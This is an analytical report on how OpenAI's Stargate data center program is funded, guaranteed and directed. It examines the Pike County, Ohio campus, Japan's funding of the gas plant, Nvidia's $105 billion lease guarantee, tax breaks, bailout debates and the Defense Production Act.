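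The direction may be looser than Lutnick made it sound. The memorandum is not legally binding. Japan gets more from it than lower tariffs, since JBIC noted that Japanese companies were interested in supplying the power equipment. The project also suits SoftBank so well that the company may have proposed it. SB Energy was already surveying private farmland near the site in late 2025, and the Energy Department approved the lease of the 189 acres in November of that year, according to Baxtel's *SB Energy*. Trump's "selection" may have been closer to approving a loan application for a plan SoftBank already wanted than to giving an order.

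Arguably, Americans paid for the gas plant through the tariff cut, since the government gave up public revenue in return for the investment. This argument has some merit, but the amount is hard to estimate. The cut was in return for Japan's whole $550 billion promise, of which the gas plant is about 6%, and nobody knows how much revenue the higher tariffs would have raised or whether Trump would have kept them. The government also gets a share of the plant's cash. It seems more accurate to record Japan as the payer and treat who directed the spending as a separate question.

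So the funding is foreign public money that the US government directs. "Private" is the least accurate label available, even though a private company gets most of the electricity.

### Who would own the gas plant

It is unclear who will own the plant. In February, the Commerce Department said that SB Energy would operate it. By September, SB Energy was telling investors that it did not expect to own or operate any of the gas plants, and that another SoftBank affiliate was developing them. After reviewing the filing, Latitude Media (2026) reported that the US government would own the plant. *Details emerge about US-Japan deal's massive gas, nuclear AI projects* (Marshall and Camacho, 2026) reports that Japan and the United States will jointly own two similar gas projects in Texas and Pennsylvania. That would fit the memorandum, under which the US manages the company that holds each investment.

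Managing that company may not mean running the plant, however. The memorandum refers separately to the "managing or governing body" of the underlying project, which passes cash up to the holding company. A SoftBank affiliate could run the plant day to day while federal officials only collect and divide the proceeds. The plant's terms for selling power will probably matter most. A government that sold electricity to OpenAI's data center at the market price would be an ordinary supplier. If it sold below cost, it would be giving up part of its own returns to subsidize the campus.

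SB Energy also told investors that nobody had yet financed, contracted or built the gas plants. This is hard to reconcile with $33.3 billion of "Japanese funding" unless one counts that figure as announced money. The April loan was for an initial investment in the project and may cover little more than development costs and early equipment orders.

### Nvidia's guarantee

Lenders' reluctance to rely on OpenAI was less of an obstacle in Pike County, because Nvidia provided credit support. It signed guarantees covering leases for the first 4.25 gigawatts, with its total payments capped at $105 billion, as Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026) reported from the company's filing. The guarantee works like this:

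1. OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to pay its rent.
2. SB Energy leases the buildings to someone else or sells them. Nvidia can help find a tenant or take over a lease itself.
3. If the proceeds fall short of a guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia pays the difference, up to the cap.
4. OpenAI owes Nvidia whatever Nvidia has paid.

Nvidia's obligations begin with each lease, so it has none before 2028. They end after 20 years, or earlier if OpenAI terminates the lease or earns a satisfactory credit rating. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* reports that the guarantee covers some power and transmission costs as well as the buildings.

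Nvidia's guarantee is the best evidence that the data center is private. It is capped at about 42% of the reported $250 billion cost, which excludes chips. If the Treasury had signed the same guarantee, the campus would have become state-backed. Nvidia signed it because it wants the campus to use its chips, and the US government has no part in the guarantee.

The guarantee is weakest when lenders would most need it. If demand for AI collapsed, OpenAI might stop paying, other tenants would be scarce, and Nvidia's own sales would be falling. OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia would then be worth very little. Lenders would still be much safer than with OpenAI's promise alone, because Nvidia sells to the whole industry.

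Nvidia's guarantee so far covers nine of the 17 buildings. Nvidia can extend it to the other eight, which have about 3.8 gigawatts of capacity, but doesn't have to. If it declines, lenders may want another guarantor for those buildings. Few companies could take on a guarantee of that size, so the need for one could well lead to a request for federal credit support.

### Does anyone call it Stargate?

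OpenAI, SoftBank and the government have all avoided the name "Stargate" in their main announcements about the campus. OpenAI's August statement doesn't use it. Neither does SB Energy (2026), a joint release with Nvidia that quotes Altman and Son. Federal officials first called the project the "Portsmouth Powered Land Project" and later the "PORTS Technology Campus."

The omission is a little odd, because in January OpenAI (2026) had described its partnership with SB Energy as "part of Stargate." The Pike County campus has the same developer, tenant and two investors as the Milam County site, which everyone counts as Stargate. The partners also defined Stargate in 2025 as OpenAI's overall platform for AI infrastructure. By that definition, an 8-gigawatt OpenAI campus belongs in the program whatever it is called, but a tally should note that this is an inference.

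The four-year schedule that Son originally promised for Stargate ends in January 2029, and at most about a tenth of the campus is likely to be running by then. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and construction to continue through 2032. Counting the whole campus toward the $500 billion goal would therefore greatly overstate the program's progress. The US-Japan agreement sets a similar deadline for Japan's investments, 19 January 2029, which is the day before Trump's term ends and less than two years after construction of the first gas plant is due to start.

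### Permits and construction in December

Latitude Media reported that four months after the March groundbreaking, workers were still demolishing old enrichment buildings and preparing the ground for the first phase. In November, SB Energy said it was starting to grade a limited area it had permits for and would begin building the first 800 megawatts before the end of the year, according to *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026).

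The Army Corps permit for the private land is late. Key parts of the federal review were scheduled to finish in late December 2026, but in September the Permitting Council noted a delay because SB Energy had redrawn the project area to avoid a "cultural site." Neither SB Energy nor the Corps told Forster what the site was. SB Energy said it had several reasons for dropping the parcels.

Ohio regulators are considering a first gas plant of about 1.7 gigawatts, less than a fifth of the 9.2 gigawatts announced. Its developer hopes to start building in early 2027 and to produce power from the third quarter of 2028. Salley found plans for a 33-mile pipeline to supply the gas.

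#### Is the project too big?

Gearino (2026) reported in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* that analysts saw more pitfalls than promise in the power plant. Latitude Media was also skeptical of the developer, SB Energy. In June 2026, the company had about 2.2 gigawatts of solar and battery projects in operation, but no data centers or gas plants. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $138.7 million, compared with $430 billion in contracted future revenue from data centers.

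The developers respond that they don't have to build everything at once. OpenAI says the first 800 megawatts can run mostly on AEP's existing lines, and each of the 17 buildings has its own lease. SB Energy can also hire experienced contractors, and ENR reported that two large engineering firms, Bechtel and Kiewit, had joined the project. This is a good answer for the first phase, but it does not help much with the remaining nine-tenths, which need new power plants and transmission lines to be finished at about the same time as the buildings. The regional grid is unlikely to have enough spare power to replace the gas plants if Japan's money comes late.

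#### Is the environmental review too fast?

SB Energy applied for its Army Corps permit on 27 May, so the original schedule allowed about seven months for a project that could cover thousands of acres. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026), the first gas plant could emit over 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, plus nearly 2,400 tons of other pollutants, including those that form smog and soot. Pike County already has the ninth-highest cancer rate in Ohio.

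Defenders of FAST-41 reply that it sets deadlines without waiving any environmental law. Events since June mostly support them. Ohio's environmental agency found SB Energy's water-quality application incomplete in July and asked for more information on wetlands and endangered species. According to the Permitting Council, the change that delayed the Corps permit also greatly reduced the harm to cultural sites. A review that was only a formality would be unlikely to produce either result. But the hardest decisions, on the wetlands and the gas plant, remain, and officials who have already held a groundbreaking ceremony may find it awkward to refuse approval.

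### The six questions in Pike County

The data center and the gas plant need separate answers.

| Question | Data center | Gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it? | SB Energy, after the government offered the federal site | Unclear, but probably SoftBank and the US government together |
| Who pays? | SB Energy, its lenders and OpenAI | Japan, through a state lender and state-insured bank loans |
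| Who bears the losses? | Nvidia, up to its cap, then SB Energy and its lenders | Mainly Japan |
| Who directs it? | SB Energy and OpenAI | The US government, at least in selecting it and managing the investment |
| Can the government compel anyone to take part? | No | It can press Japan with tariffs, but no company is known to have been forced to join |
| Has it consolidated rivals? | No | No |

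The data center counts as federally facilitated because it has benefited from two specific federal acts, the land lease and the FAST-41 listing, and no US agency is known to bear any material part of its cost or risk.

Even if the data center is counted together with the plant that is supposed to power most of it, the campus does not reach the threshold for US state backing, because the $33.3 billion is Japan's money and Japan bears most of the risk. If that money counted as US government support, it would be about 6% of the whole project at the reported cost with chips, about 12% without chips, and almost exactly a tenth with Epoch AI's lower costs for data centers and chips. Whether the campus reached the threshold would then depend on which cost estimate one believed.

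The gas plant does not fit neatly into any of the four categories. They assume that a government pays before it directs, but here the US government directs an investment that another country pays for. The plant isn't state-backed, because American taxpayers carry little of the cost. It has two features of mobilization, federal direction and a large claim on public resources. It lacks the third, compulsion, because the tariff threat is aimed at Japan's government, and SoftBank and AEP seem to have joined willingly. The best entry for now is "US-directed, with foreign public funding," listed separately from the data center and marked as mostly announced. That entry should change if officials start ordering the plant's operators to prioritize OpenAI over other customers, or forcing suppliers to deliver its turbines first.

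## Tax relief and requests for federal guarantees

Governments can exempt a company from a tax or guarantee its debts, and neither form of support appears as an outlay in a project's financing. The federal government has given Stargate fairly little such support so far, and almost all of it is open to every company in the country. OpenAI asked for much more in 2025. The largest tax breaks come from states and counties, so they fall outside the four categories, which cover only the federal government.

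### How to price support that costs nothing today

Tax relief lets a company pay less tax or pay it later. Its value is the tax the company would normally have paid minus what it actually pays. This figure can overstate the cost to the public, because a county that waives the tax on a data center gives up nothing if the developer would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

A loan guarantee is worth roughly the chance of default times the loss in a default, less any fee the borrower pays. Suppose the Treasury guarantees a $10 billion loan to a data center developer:

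- The developer has a 10% chance of defaulting.
- If it defaults, selling the buildings would recover $6 billion, leaving a loss of $4 billion.
- The expected loss is 10% of $4 billion, or $400 million.
- The developer pays a fee of $100 million, so the subsidy is $300 million.

The Treasury would lose either nothing or about $4 billion on this loan, not $400 million. The loss would probably come during a slump, when other borrowers were also defaulting and nobody wanted the buildings, so a private guarantor would charge more than $400 million. The full $10 billion still counts in the test for state backing, because the $300 million is only an estimate of the average cost.

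A guarantee can also increase how much gets built. At Abilene, the owners put up about $5 billion in cash, about a third of the cost of the buildings. If lenders had accepted a tenth because the Treasury guaranteed the loans, the same cash would have supported $50 billion of buildings instead of about $15 billion.

### The immediate write-off for equipment

Companies pay 21% federal income tax on their profits after deducting the cost of equipment. For computers, the normal schedule spreads the deduction over six tax years. The tax law of July 2025 restored an earlier rule that lets companies deduct the whole cost in the first year. For a profitable company that buys $10 billion of chips, the tax savings are as follows.

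| Year | Normal schedule | Immediate write-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $420 million | $2,100 million |
| 2 | $672 million | 0 |
| 3 | $403 million | 0 |
| 4 | $242 million | 0 |
| 5 | $242 million | 0 |
| 6 | $121 million | 0 |
| Total | $2,100 million | $2,100 million |

The total tax savings are the same, so the company gains only from having the money sooner. At an interest rate of 8%, about what Oracle pays on its latest notes, the savings on the normal schedule are worth $1,840 million today. The write-off is worth $260 million more, or 2.6% of the price of the chips. For the $16 billion to $40 billion of chips at Abilene, that is $0.4 billion to $1 billion, less than 2% of the cost of the campus. The gain is larger for equipment with a longer tax life, because its normal schedule is slower, but it is still only about 8% on a 15-year schedule.

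These percentages understate the effect on the government's cash. A company that buys more chips every year can keep postponing its tax, so the Treasury collects less for as long as the boom lasts. If the company fails before the postponed tax comes due, the Treasury never collects it.

Still, the write-off is little help in classifying Stargate, because Google and Meta can also use it for their data centers, and a bakery can use it for an oven. It is worth more to Oracle, which has profits to deduct from, than to OpenAI, which doesn't yet. No official has to decide anything about a particular project, so it doesn't move Abilene out of the "endorsed" category.

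### The request for a 35% tax credit

A tax credit is much more valuable than a faster deduction because it comes straight off the tax bill. A 35% credit on $10 billion of chips would be worth $3.5 billion, more than 13 times the gain from the faster deduction.

In a letter dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked the White House science office to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which Congress had created to bring chip factories back to the United States (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI wanted the credit to cover AI data centers, AI server production, suppliers of chip factories, and grid equipment such as transformers. Lehane argued that this would lower the cost of capital, reduce the risk of early investment, and draw in private money.

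Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) put the credit at 35% and noted that OpenAI wanted the administration to work with Congress to expand it. If all of a data center's costs qualified, the credit would be worth about $11 billion at Abilene and $175 billion on the full $500 billion. That is three and a half times the one-tenth threshold, so the expanded credit alone would make the whole Stargate program state-backed.

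The real figure would depend on how Congress worded the extension. If it extended the credit to server makers but not to data centers, Stargate would benefit only as far as those makers cut their prices. In a letter to Altman dated 28 January, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether "AI server production" included buying chips for data centers and whether OpenAI still supported the credit (Warren, 2026).

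In his letter, Lehane also recommended grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of products such as copper, transformers and cables. He suggested starting with the Defense Production Act and the Energy Department's loan office. In an earlier letter to the White House (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), Warren described this as a request for guarantees or grants that could prop up OpenAI's own data center investments. Her description goes further than Lehane's letter, though OpenAI would gain from cheaper and more plentiful transformers. She had better evidence in a March 2025 letter in which OpenAI sought "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure. Those companies include OpenAI's partners and arguably OpenAI itself.

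### The backstop remark and the retreat

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would make chip financing possible. She replied "exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

Friar also said that a guarantee lowers the cost of borrowing and raises the loan-to-value ratio, the share of an asset's price that lenders will cover. She added that the US government had been "incredibly forward-leaning" and understood that AI was almost a national strategic asset, according to the news report *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*.

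She withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point," according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. But in a podcast interview released the same day, Altman said that, given the size of AI's likely effect on the economy, he thought the government "ends up as the insurer of last resort," according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*

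On 6 November, Altman wrote that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout of AI." LexisNexis' *OpenAI's Altman urges U.S. to expand Chips Act tax credit* reports that Altman repeated the request for the tax credit the next day.

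Altman's two positions are consistent in the sense that a guarantee pays out only when a borrower fails, while a tax credit goes to every company that builds, whether or not it succeeds. Most of the anger in November 2025 was about the guarantee, but the credit could easily be the larger subsidy. In the examples above, the guarantee on a $10 billion loan costs taxpayers $300 million on average, and the credit on $10 billion of chips costs them $3.5 billion for certain.

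### What Washington has granted since

The US government has not publicly guaranteed any of OpenAI's borrowing or rent. Warren asked Sacks in November 2025 whether officials had planned an "explicit or implicit" backstop for any AI company, and he still hadn't answered when she wrote to Altman in January. A year after Friar's remark, *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), a 20 November statement by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, urged Democrats to rule out public funds for the industry under any circumstances.

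The closest thing to federal credit for a Stargate campus is a loan for the Texas grid. In July 2026, the Trump administration approved a $3.26 billion loan for about 100 transmission projects across the state. *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid* (Patteson, 2026) links the loan to demand from data centers. The three Stargate campuses on that grid, which serves most of Texas, will cost about $117 billion by Epoch AI's estimates, so the loan would be under 3% of their cost even if they were the only customers to benefit.

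Some critics think that looking for a guarantee misses most of the government's help. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, use a distinction that the law professor Cheryl Block drew after the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. An overt bailout gives a company cash or credit guarantees. A covert bailout helps it through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition, in a way that hides who benefits. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer classify the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate passed in November 2026 and sent to the House, as a covert bailout. They also object to the Securities and Exchange Commission's exemption of certain data center debt from important requirements that summer, which makes the debt easier to package and sell to investors.

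They concede that the bill does not explicitly make taxpayers bail out AI companies. Under the six questions, looser rules are facilitation at most, because investors still take the losses. The decision on data center debt deserves more attention than the bill. If that decision spreads risky loans through pension funds and insurers, a collapse would hurt more people, and a future government would find it harder to do nothing.

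### Sales and property tax in Texas

Texas waives its 6.25% state sales tax on equipment for large data centers that meet certain conditions. On $16 billion to $40 billion of chips, a full exemption is worth $1 billion to $2.5 billion. This saving is permanent, unlike the federal write-off, which only delays tax.

Abilene also has a property tax abatement, an agreement by local government to waive part of the tax on new property for a set time. Texas law limits such agreements to ten years, and school districts, which usually levy the largest share of property tax, can't join them. If city and county taxes total 1.5% of a property's value each year, waiving them entirely on $15 billion of buildings for ten years would save the owners $2.25 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because buildings lose value and appraisers often value them below cost.

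Under the low estimate for chips, the two Texas tax breaks could be worth up to about $3.3 billion, slightly over a tenth of Epoch AI's $31.2 billion figure for the campus. They don't justify calling Abilene state-backed. Texas and its towns compete with other states for factories, warehouses and data centers of all kinds, so their tax breaks don't show that the federal government has begun to mobilize anything. Someone who counted every level of government would reasonably put Abilene near the border between "facilitated" and "state-backed."

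### Ohio's sales tax exemption

Ohio can waive its entire 5.75% sales tax for qualifying data centers for up to 15 years, according to *Mid-day Briefing* (2026), a news summary. Energy Central's *Energy IS a Business. So is Standing Up a Data Center* cites Ohio Department of Taxation figures showing that the exemption cost the state about $555 million in 2024 and $1.6 billion in 2025. The original estimate for 2025 was $136 million. Local governments lost another $166.8 million in 2024. State lawmakers tried to repeal the exemption, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the repeal.

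The chips for the Pike County campus could cost over $250 billion. Exempting them from Ohio's 5.75% sales tax would cost the state more than $14 billion, or nine times what the exemption cost for all of Ohio's data centers in 2025. OpenAI would probably also have to replace the chips at least once during its 20-year lease, because they wear out or become obsolete. SB Energy was still discussing the exemption with the state in November 2026.

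### The Pike County term sheet

On 18 November 2026, the Pike County commissioners approved a term sheet with SB Energy, a non-binding summary of the main points of a deal still under negotiation. The lawyers had finished it at 1:30 that morning, and *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026) reports that the commissioners had never seen the full document together before the meeting. The county's lawyer said there would be no money until the two sides signed a definitive agreement, and six days later he told residents at a crowded public hearing that "nothing has been decided" (Salley, 2026, *Do our lives not matter?*).

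The main exchange is in the term sheet itself, Pike County (2026). Each data center building would get a 15-year exemption from all real property tax. SB Energy would instead make "payments in lieu of taxes," mostly to schools and local governments near the site:

- Early payments of $10 million on signing, $40 million in 2027, $50 million in 2028 and $20 million in 2029. These total $120 million, and SB Energy owes them even if no building is running.
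- About $5.41 million a year for each operating building, for 15 years. For all 17 buildings, this comes to $1.38 billion.

The sum matches the advertised $1.5 billion only if SB Energy builds everything. If it stopped after the nine buildings Nvidia has guaranteed so far, the total would be about $850 million.

#### How much tax would the county give up?

Any estimate depends on assumptions because the buildings don't exist yet. Ohio taxes real property on 35% of its market value, according to Resources for the Future's *The Energy Transition and Local Government Finance*. An annual tax of about 4.3% on that portion would equal 1.5% of the full value. Much of the reported $250 billion cost, which excludes chips, is for power and cooling equipment that may not count as real property. The table shows three possibilities, assuming values stay constant for 15 years.

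| Share of the $250 billion that is taxable | Tax waived over 15 years | After subtracting the $1.5 billion in payments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.6 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 25% | $14.1 billion | $12.6 billion |
| 50% | $28.1 billion | $26.6 billion |

Even in the lowest case, the waived tax is nearly four times the payments. The two would be equal only if each building had a taxable value of about $390 million, but each building's share of the reported cost is nearly $15 billion.

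The 100% exemption is close to what other data centers in the region can get. In January 2026, neighboring Scioto County was considering a 75% exemption, also for 15 years, for a $1 billion data center, according to Scioto Post's *Scioto County Commissioners Weigh Tax Incentives for $1 Billion Data Center Project*. The local offer therefore looks more like ordinary competition for investment than a favor for a national priority.

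The federal lease makes little difference to the tax relief. Local governments can't tax land that the United States owns, so SB Energy avoids property tax on the 189 acres it has leased. But nearly all the value will be in the buildings, and the term sheet sets the same exemption and annual payment for each one. WKKJ's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026) also found that only two of the 17 planned data centers are on federal property.

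#### The rest of the package

The full package is worth $3 billion to $4 billion. Apart from the payments in lieu of taxes, the largest part is a guarantee that Pike County would still receive $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion over 15 years if the state exempts the campus from sales tax. Even the top of that range is less than the $2.5 billion that a 1% county sales tax would raise on the first set of chips, valued at $250 billion.

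SB Energy would pay the county another $300 million, but only if a new county port authority approves a full sales tax exemption for construction materials. It would pay $100 million when it finances each of the first, third and fifth buildings. The county would get this money in exchange for a further tax break, which would also reduce the state's tax revenue.

Still, $1.5 billion to $4 billion is a lot of money for a rural county, and far more than the "hundreds of millions of dollars" in state and local tax revenue that OpenAI predicted in August for the life of the project. The commissioners may also be right that SB Energy would have gone elsewhere, at least for the buildings on private land, if they had demanded the full tax.

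If Ohio grants the sales tax exemption, the forgone state sales tax on the first set of chips and the forgone property tax would total $18 billion to $41 billion, about 4% to 8% of the reported $500 billion cost. Tax breaks on construction materials and replacement chips could raise the total above 10%. None of this support is federal, and nearly all of it was still a proposal in December 2026.

### Do lenders already assume a rescue?

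A government can lower a company's borrowing costs without promising anything, if lenders believe it would step in. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies, borrowed at low rates for decades because investors assumed the government would back them, even though their debts had no federal guarantee. In 2008 the government took control of both companies and protected their lenders. If lenders think the same way about OpenAI, the state is already an implicit guarantor of Stargate, and official denials matter less than they seem to.

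Warren wrote in her letters that OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of spending over eight years, and that its partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for it. She suspected that the company might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the wider economy so that officials would have to help it. Her estimate of a $300 billion gap between OpenAI's commitments and its revenue is rough. It leaves out revenue from 2026 and 2027, which would narrow the gap, but it also assumes that OpenAI could spend all its later revenue on these commitments, even though it also has to pay staff and other bills.

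In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht doubts that a bailout is OpenAI's main goal, since a rescued OpenAI might never regain the trust of investors or the public. He argues that the company benefits from merely seeming too big to fail, because officials who believe the economy depends on a company are more likely to give it the permits and legal protections it asks for. On this view, Friar's remark could have helped OpenAI even though she withdrew it.

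Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, told TechStory that AI companies are "not banks" and "not too big to fail." A bank failure can set off runs on other banks and stop people from making payments, but if OpenAI failed, its customers could switch to Anthropic or Google within days. This argument is strong for OpenAI alone but weaker if the whole industry fails at once, because the damage would then come through lenders and suppliers. Washington also rescued AIG in 2008, an insurer that had guaranteed more debt than it could cover. Semafor noted that some investors have already compared Nvidia to AIG.

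The terms lenders set for OpenAI are better evidence than theories about what Washington would do, and they mostly count against an assumed rescue. Lenders refused to finance OpenAI's own data centers and charged Oracle up to 8.65% on its notes. *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026) explained that the Pike County lease needed Nvidia as a guarantor because OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating. Semafor noted that Broadcom, another chip company, had done the same for Anthropic a few weeks earlier. If lenders had been confident that the Treasury would step in, they wouldn't have needed a guarantor.

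Lenders could still be factoring in a possible federal rescue. A lender that would normally add four percentage points for default risk might add only about 3.2 if it saw a one-in-five chance that Washington would cover its losses. That would save the borrower $80 million a year on a $10 billion loan. An outsider could not separate this discount from the other factors that affect the interest rate.

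The denials don't rule out a federal rescue. Altman spoke only for OpenAI's data centers, as Warren pointed out, not for the industry or partners like Oracle. Sacks's statement was broader, but it was a social media post, which the same administration could abandon in a crisis and a later one could ignore. Lenders probably see a small chance of a rescue, but that expectation doesn't make Stargate state-backed without a promise in a law or contract. If OpenAI began to borrow tens of billions of dollars at low rates while it was still losing money and had no private company to cosign, that would suggest lenders were counting on a rescue.

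## Who started Stargate and who directs it

Private companies started Stargate, and they choose its sites, chips and customers. The US government has no known seat, share or veto in the venture, but it has legal powers that could change this quickly. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use one of them against Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. OpenAI and its partners also depend on federal goodwill in ways that aren't written into any contract, so the government's lack of formal control does not fully settle who directs Stargate.

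### The plan before the White House

The name Stargate predates the venture. Kahn's *Is Microsoft’s $100 billion ‘Stargate’ OpenAI supercomputer AI’s ‘Star Wars’ moment?* (2024) recounts that in March 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a $100 billion supercomputer by that name. Microsoft would probably have paid for it. DBTA's *Microsoft and OpenAI Reportedly Working on $100 Billion Data Center Project* adds that Stargate was the last of five planned phases of supercomputers. It was due in 2028 and would have cost about 100 times as much as some of the biggest data centers then running.

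That was a different project, with one main backer and one giant machine, so the shared name doesn't prove much. But the earlier project does show that almost ten months before Trump took office, OpenAI was looking for $100 billion worth of computing, the same amount as the first installment announced at the White House.

Abilene is better evidence, because Crusoe began building there in mid-2024. Three days after the White House event, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI and its partners had worked on Stargate for months before Trump won the election. They were therefore planning it without knowing who would be president. OpenAI was also asking the Biden administration for help. Broadband Breakfast cites a fall 2024 letter to the Commerce Department in which OpenAI complained that planning and permitting could be "lengthy and complex."

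### What the White House setting added

A few days before the inauguration, Altman spoke to Trump by phone for 25 minutes, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Japan Times (2025). He told Trump that the industry would achieve artificial general intelligence during his term. He also said that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centers to get there before China. On this account, the companies had arranged the deal themselves, and Altman was offering it to Trump to announce. Another copy of the article, Webjosh's *How Sam Altman Sidestepped Elon Musk to Win Over Donald Trump*, adds that the partners timed the announcement to let Trump take credit.

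Trump and OpenAI both gained from the announcement. Trump could call the investment a "resounding declaration of confidence in America's potential under a new president," as Bisnow's *OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle Launch $500B JV For AI Infrastructure Investment* quoted him. OpenAI got a public offer of help with power and permits, and a central place in the new administration's AI agenda even though Musk was working for Trump at the time. But the White House website had no fact sheet on Stargate when Broadband Breakfast published its story, which would be odd for a government program.

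Trump may have increased the announced figure, since Altman described a $100 billion deal on the phone and Son said that Trump had urged him to go higher. If so, the president mainly influenced the part of the plan with the least funding.

### Who makes the decisions

Formally, Son chairs the joint venture and OpenAI runs it. SoftBank and OpenAI had equal shares, so if votes followed shares, neither could have outvoted the other without support from Oracle or MGX. In practice, decisions came to be made in the separate deals that replaced the venture.

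OpenAI has the most say over where the sites go, because developers and lenders need a tenant. When it decided against expanding Abilene, it put the capacity elsewhere and Microsoft took the land. No government official is known to have taken part in that decision. Oracle and SoftBank buy most of the chips at the earlier sites. Nvidia will be the only chip supplier in Pike County, which gives a private company more control over Stargate's chips than any federal agency is known to have.

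The Financial Times reported in January 2025 that Stargate would serve only OpenAI. A federal agency that wants to use Stargate's computing power has to buy OpenAI's services like any other customer.

SoftBank probably comes closest to having influence over every layer. It has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 13% (Singh, *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*). It also owns the developer of two of OpenAI's largest campuses. OpenAI can still work with Oracle or anyone else.

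| Form of control | Federal government | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Board seats | None known | Son is chairman of the joint venture |
| Ownership | None known | SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX in the joint venture, and various developers at the sites |
| Choice of sites | Landlord for 189 acres in Pike County, and some permits | OpenAI and the developers |
| Choice of chips | None known at the US sites | Mostly Oracle, SoftBank and OpenAI, with Nvidia as sole supplier in Pike County |
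| Reserved computing power | None known | OpenAI |
| Security rules | None known that apply only to Stargate | Owners and tenants set their own |
| Purchases | Contracts for OpenAI's models | OpenAI's contract with Oracle, worth over $300 billion |

A classified agreement could be missing from this table.

#### A government stake in OpenAI

The second row of the table could change if the government takes a stake in OpenAI. In June 2026 the Trump administration and OpenAI were reportedly discussing a stake but had not settled the details (Chen, 2026, *Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake in OpenAI*). A month later, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early talks on a form of public ownership. There is no public sign of a completed deal.

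SoftBank values its roughly 13% of OpenAI at $99.6 billion, which would make a 5% stake worth about $38 billion. If OpenAI gave the government a stake that size, it would be the reverse of a subsidy. The stake wouldn't let officials run OpenAI unless the shares came with special voting rights. But it would give the government a financial reason to favor OpenAI over its rivals, and might make it harder for the government to let the company fail.

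#### The Pentagon as a customer

In June 2025, the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to prototype AI tools. Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract of the same size the next month (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

The OpenAI contract equals 0.04% of Stargate's $500 billion goal. At $30 billion a year, OpenAI's rent to Oracle would use up the contract's full value in about two and a half days. Even if OpenAI's defense work had grown tenfold since then, the total would still be 0.4% of the goal. The Pentagon can specify what the tools should do, but this gives it no say in where OpenAI builds data centers or whom else it serves. These contracts are purchases, much like the Defense Department's first contracts with OpenBrain in AI 2027.

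### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act is the main law a president could use to turn Stargate into a mobilized project. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War. Two of its parts matter here, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes both:

- **Title I** lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. He must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.
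- **Title III** lets him offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to increase the supply of essential goods.

Title I lets the government compel companies to act, but some of its powers are on firmer legal ground than others. Rozenshtein points out that the government regularly uses the act to have its orders filled first for products a company already sells. It has hardly used the broader power to allocate goods and services since the Korean War. By default, companies can also refuse orders for things they don't supply. So a president could probably get turbines or transformers delivered to a defense-related data center ahead of other buyers, but would have a harder time ordering OpenAI to build a campus it didn't want.

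Most of the Defense Production Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. Trump invoked the act again on 22 October to support oil production and refining, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026), so the administration evidently considers at least the act's financial powers still in force. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April would extend the act for five years and limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. That might not restrict its use for data center power much, since Trump has already declared an energy emergency.

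In 2026 the administration has used the Defense Production Act mostly to give companies money. Congress set aside $1 billion for it in the July 2025 budget law. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists up to $425 million for 13 coal plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal, $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York, and up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia. None of these is a Stargate project, and the full $1 billion equals 0.2 percent of Stargate's $500 billion goal.

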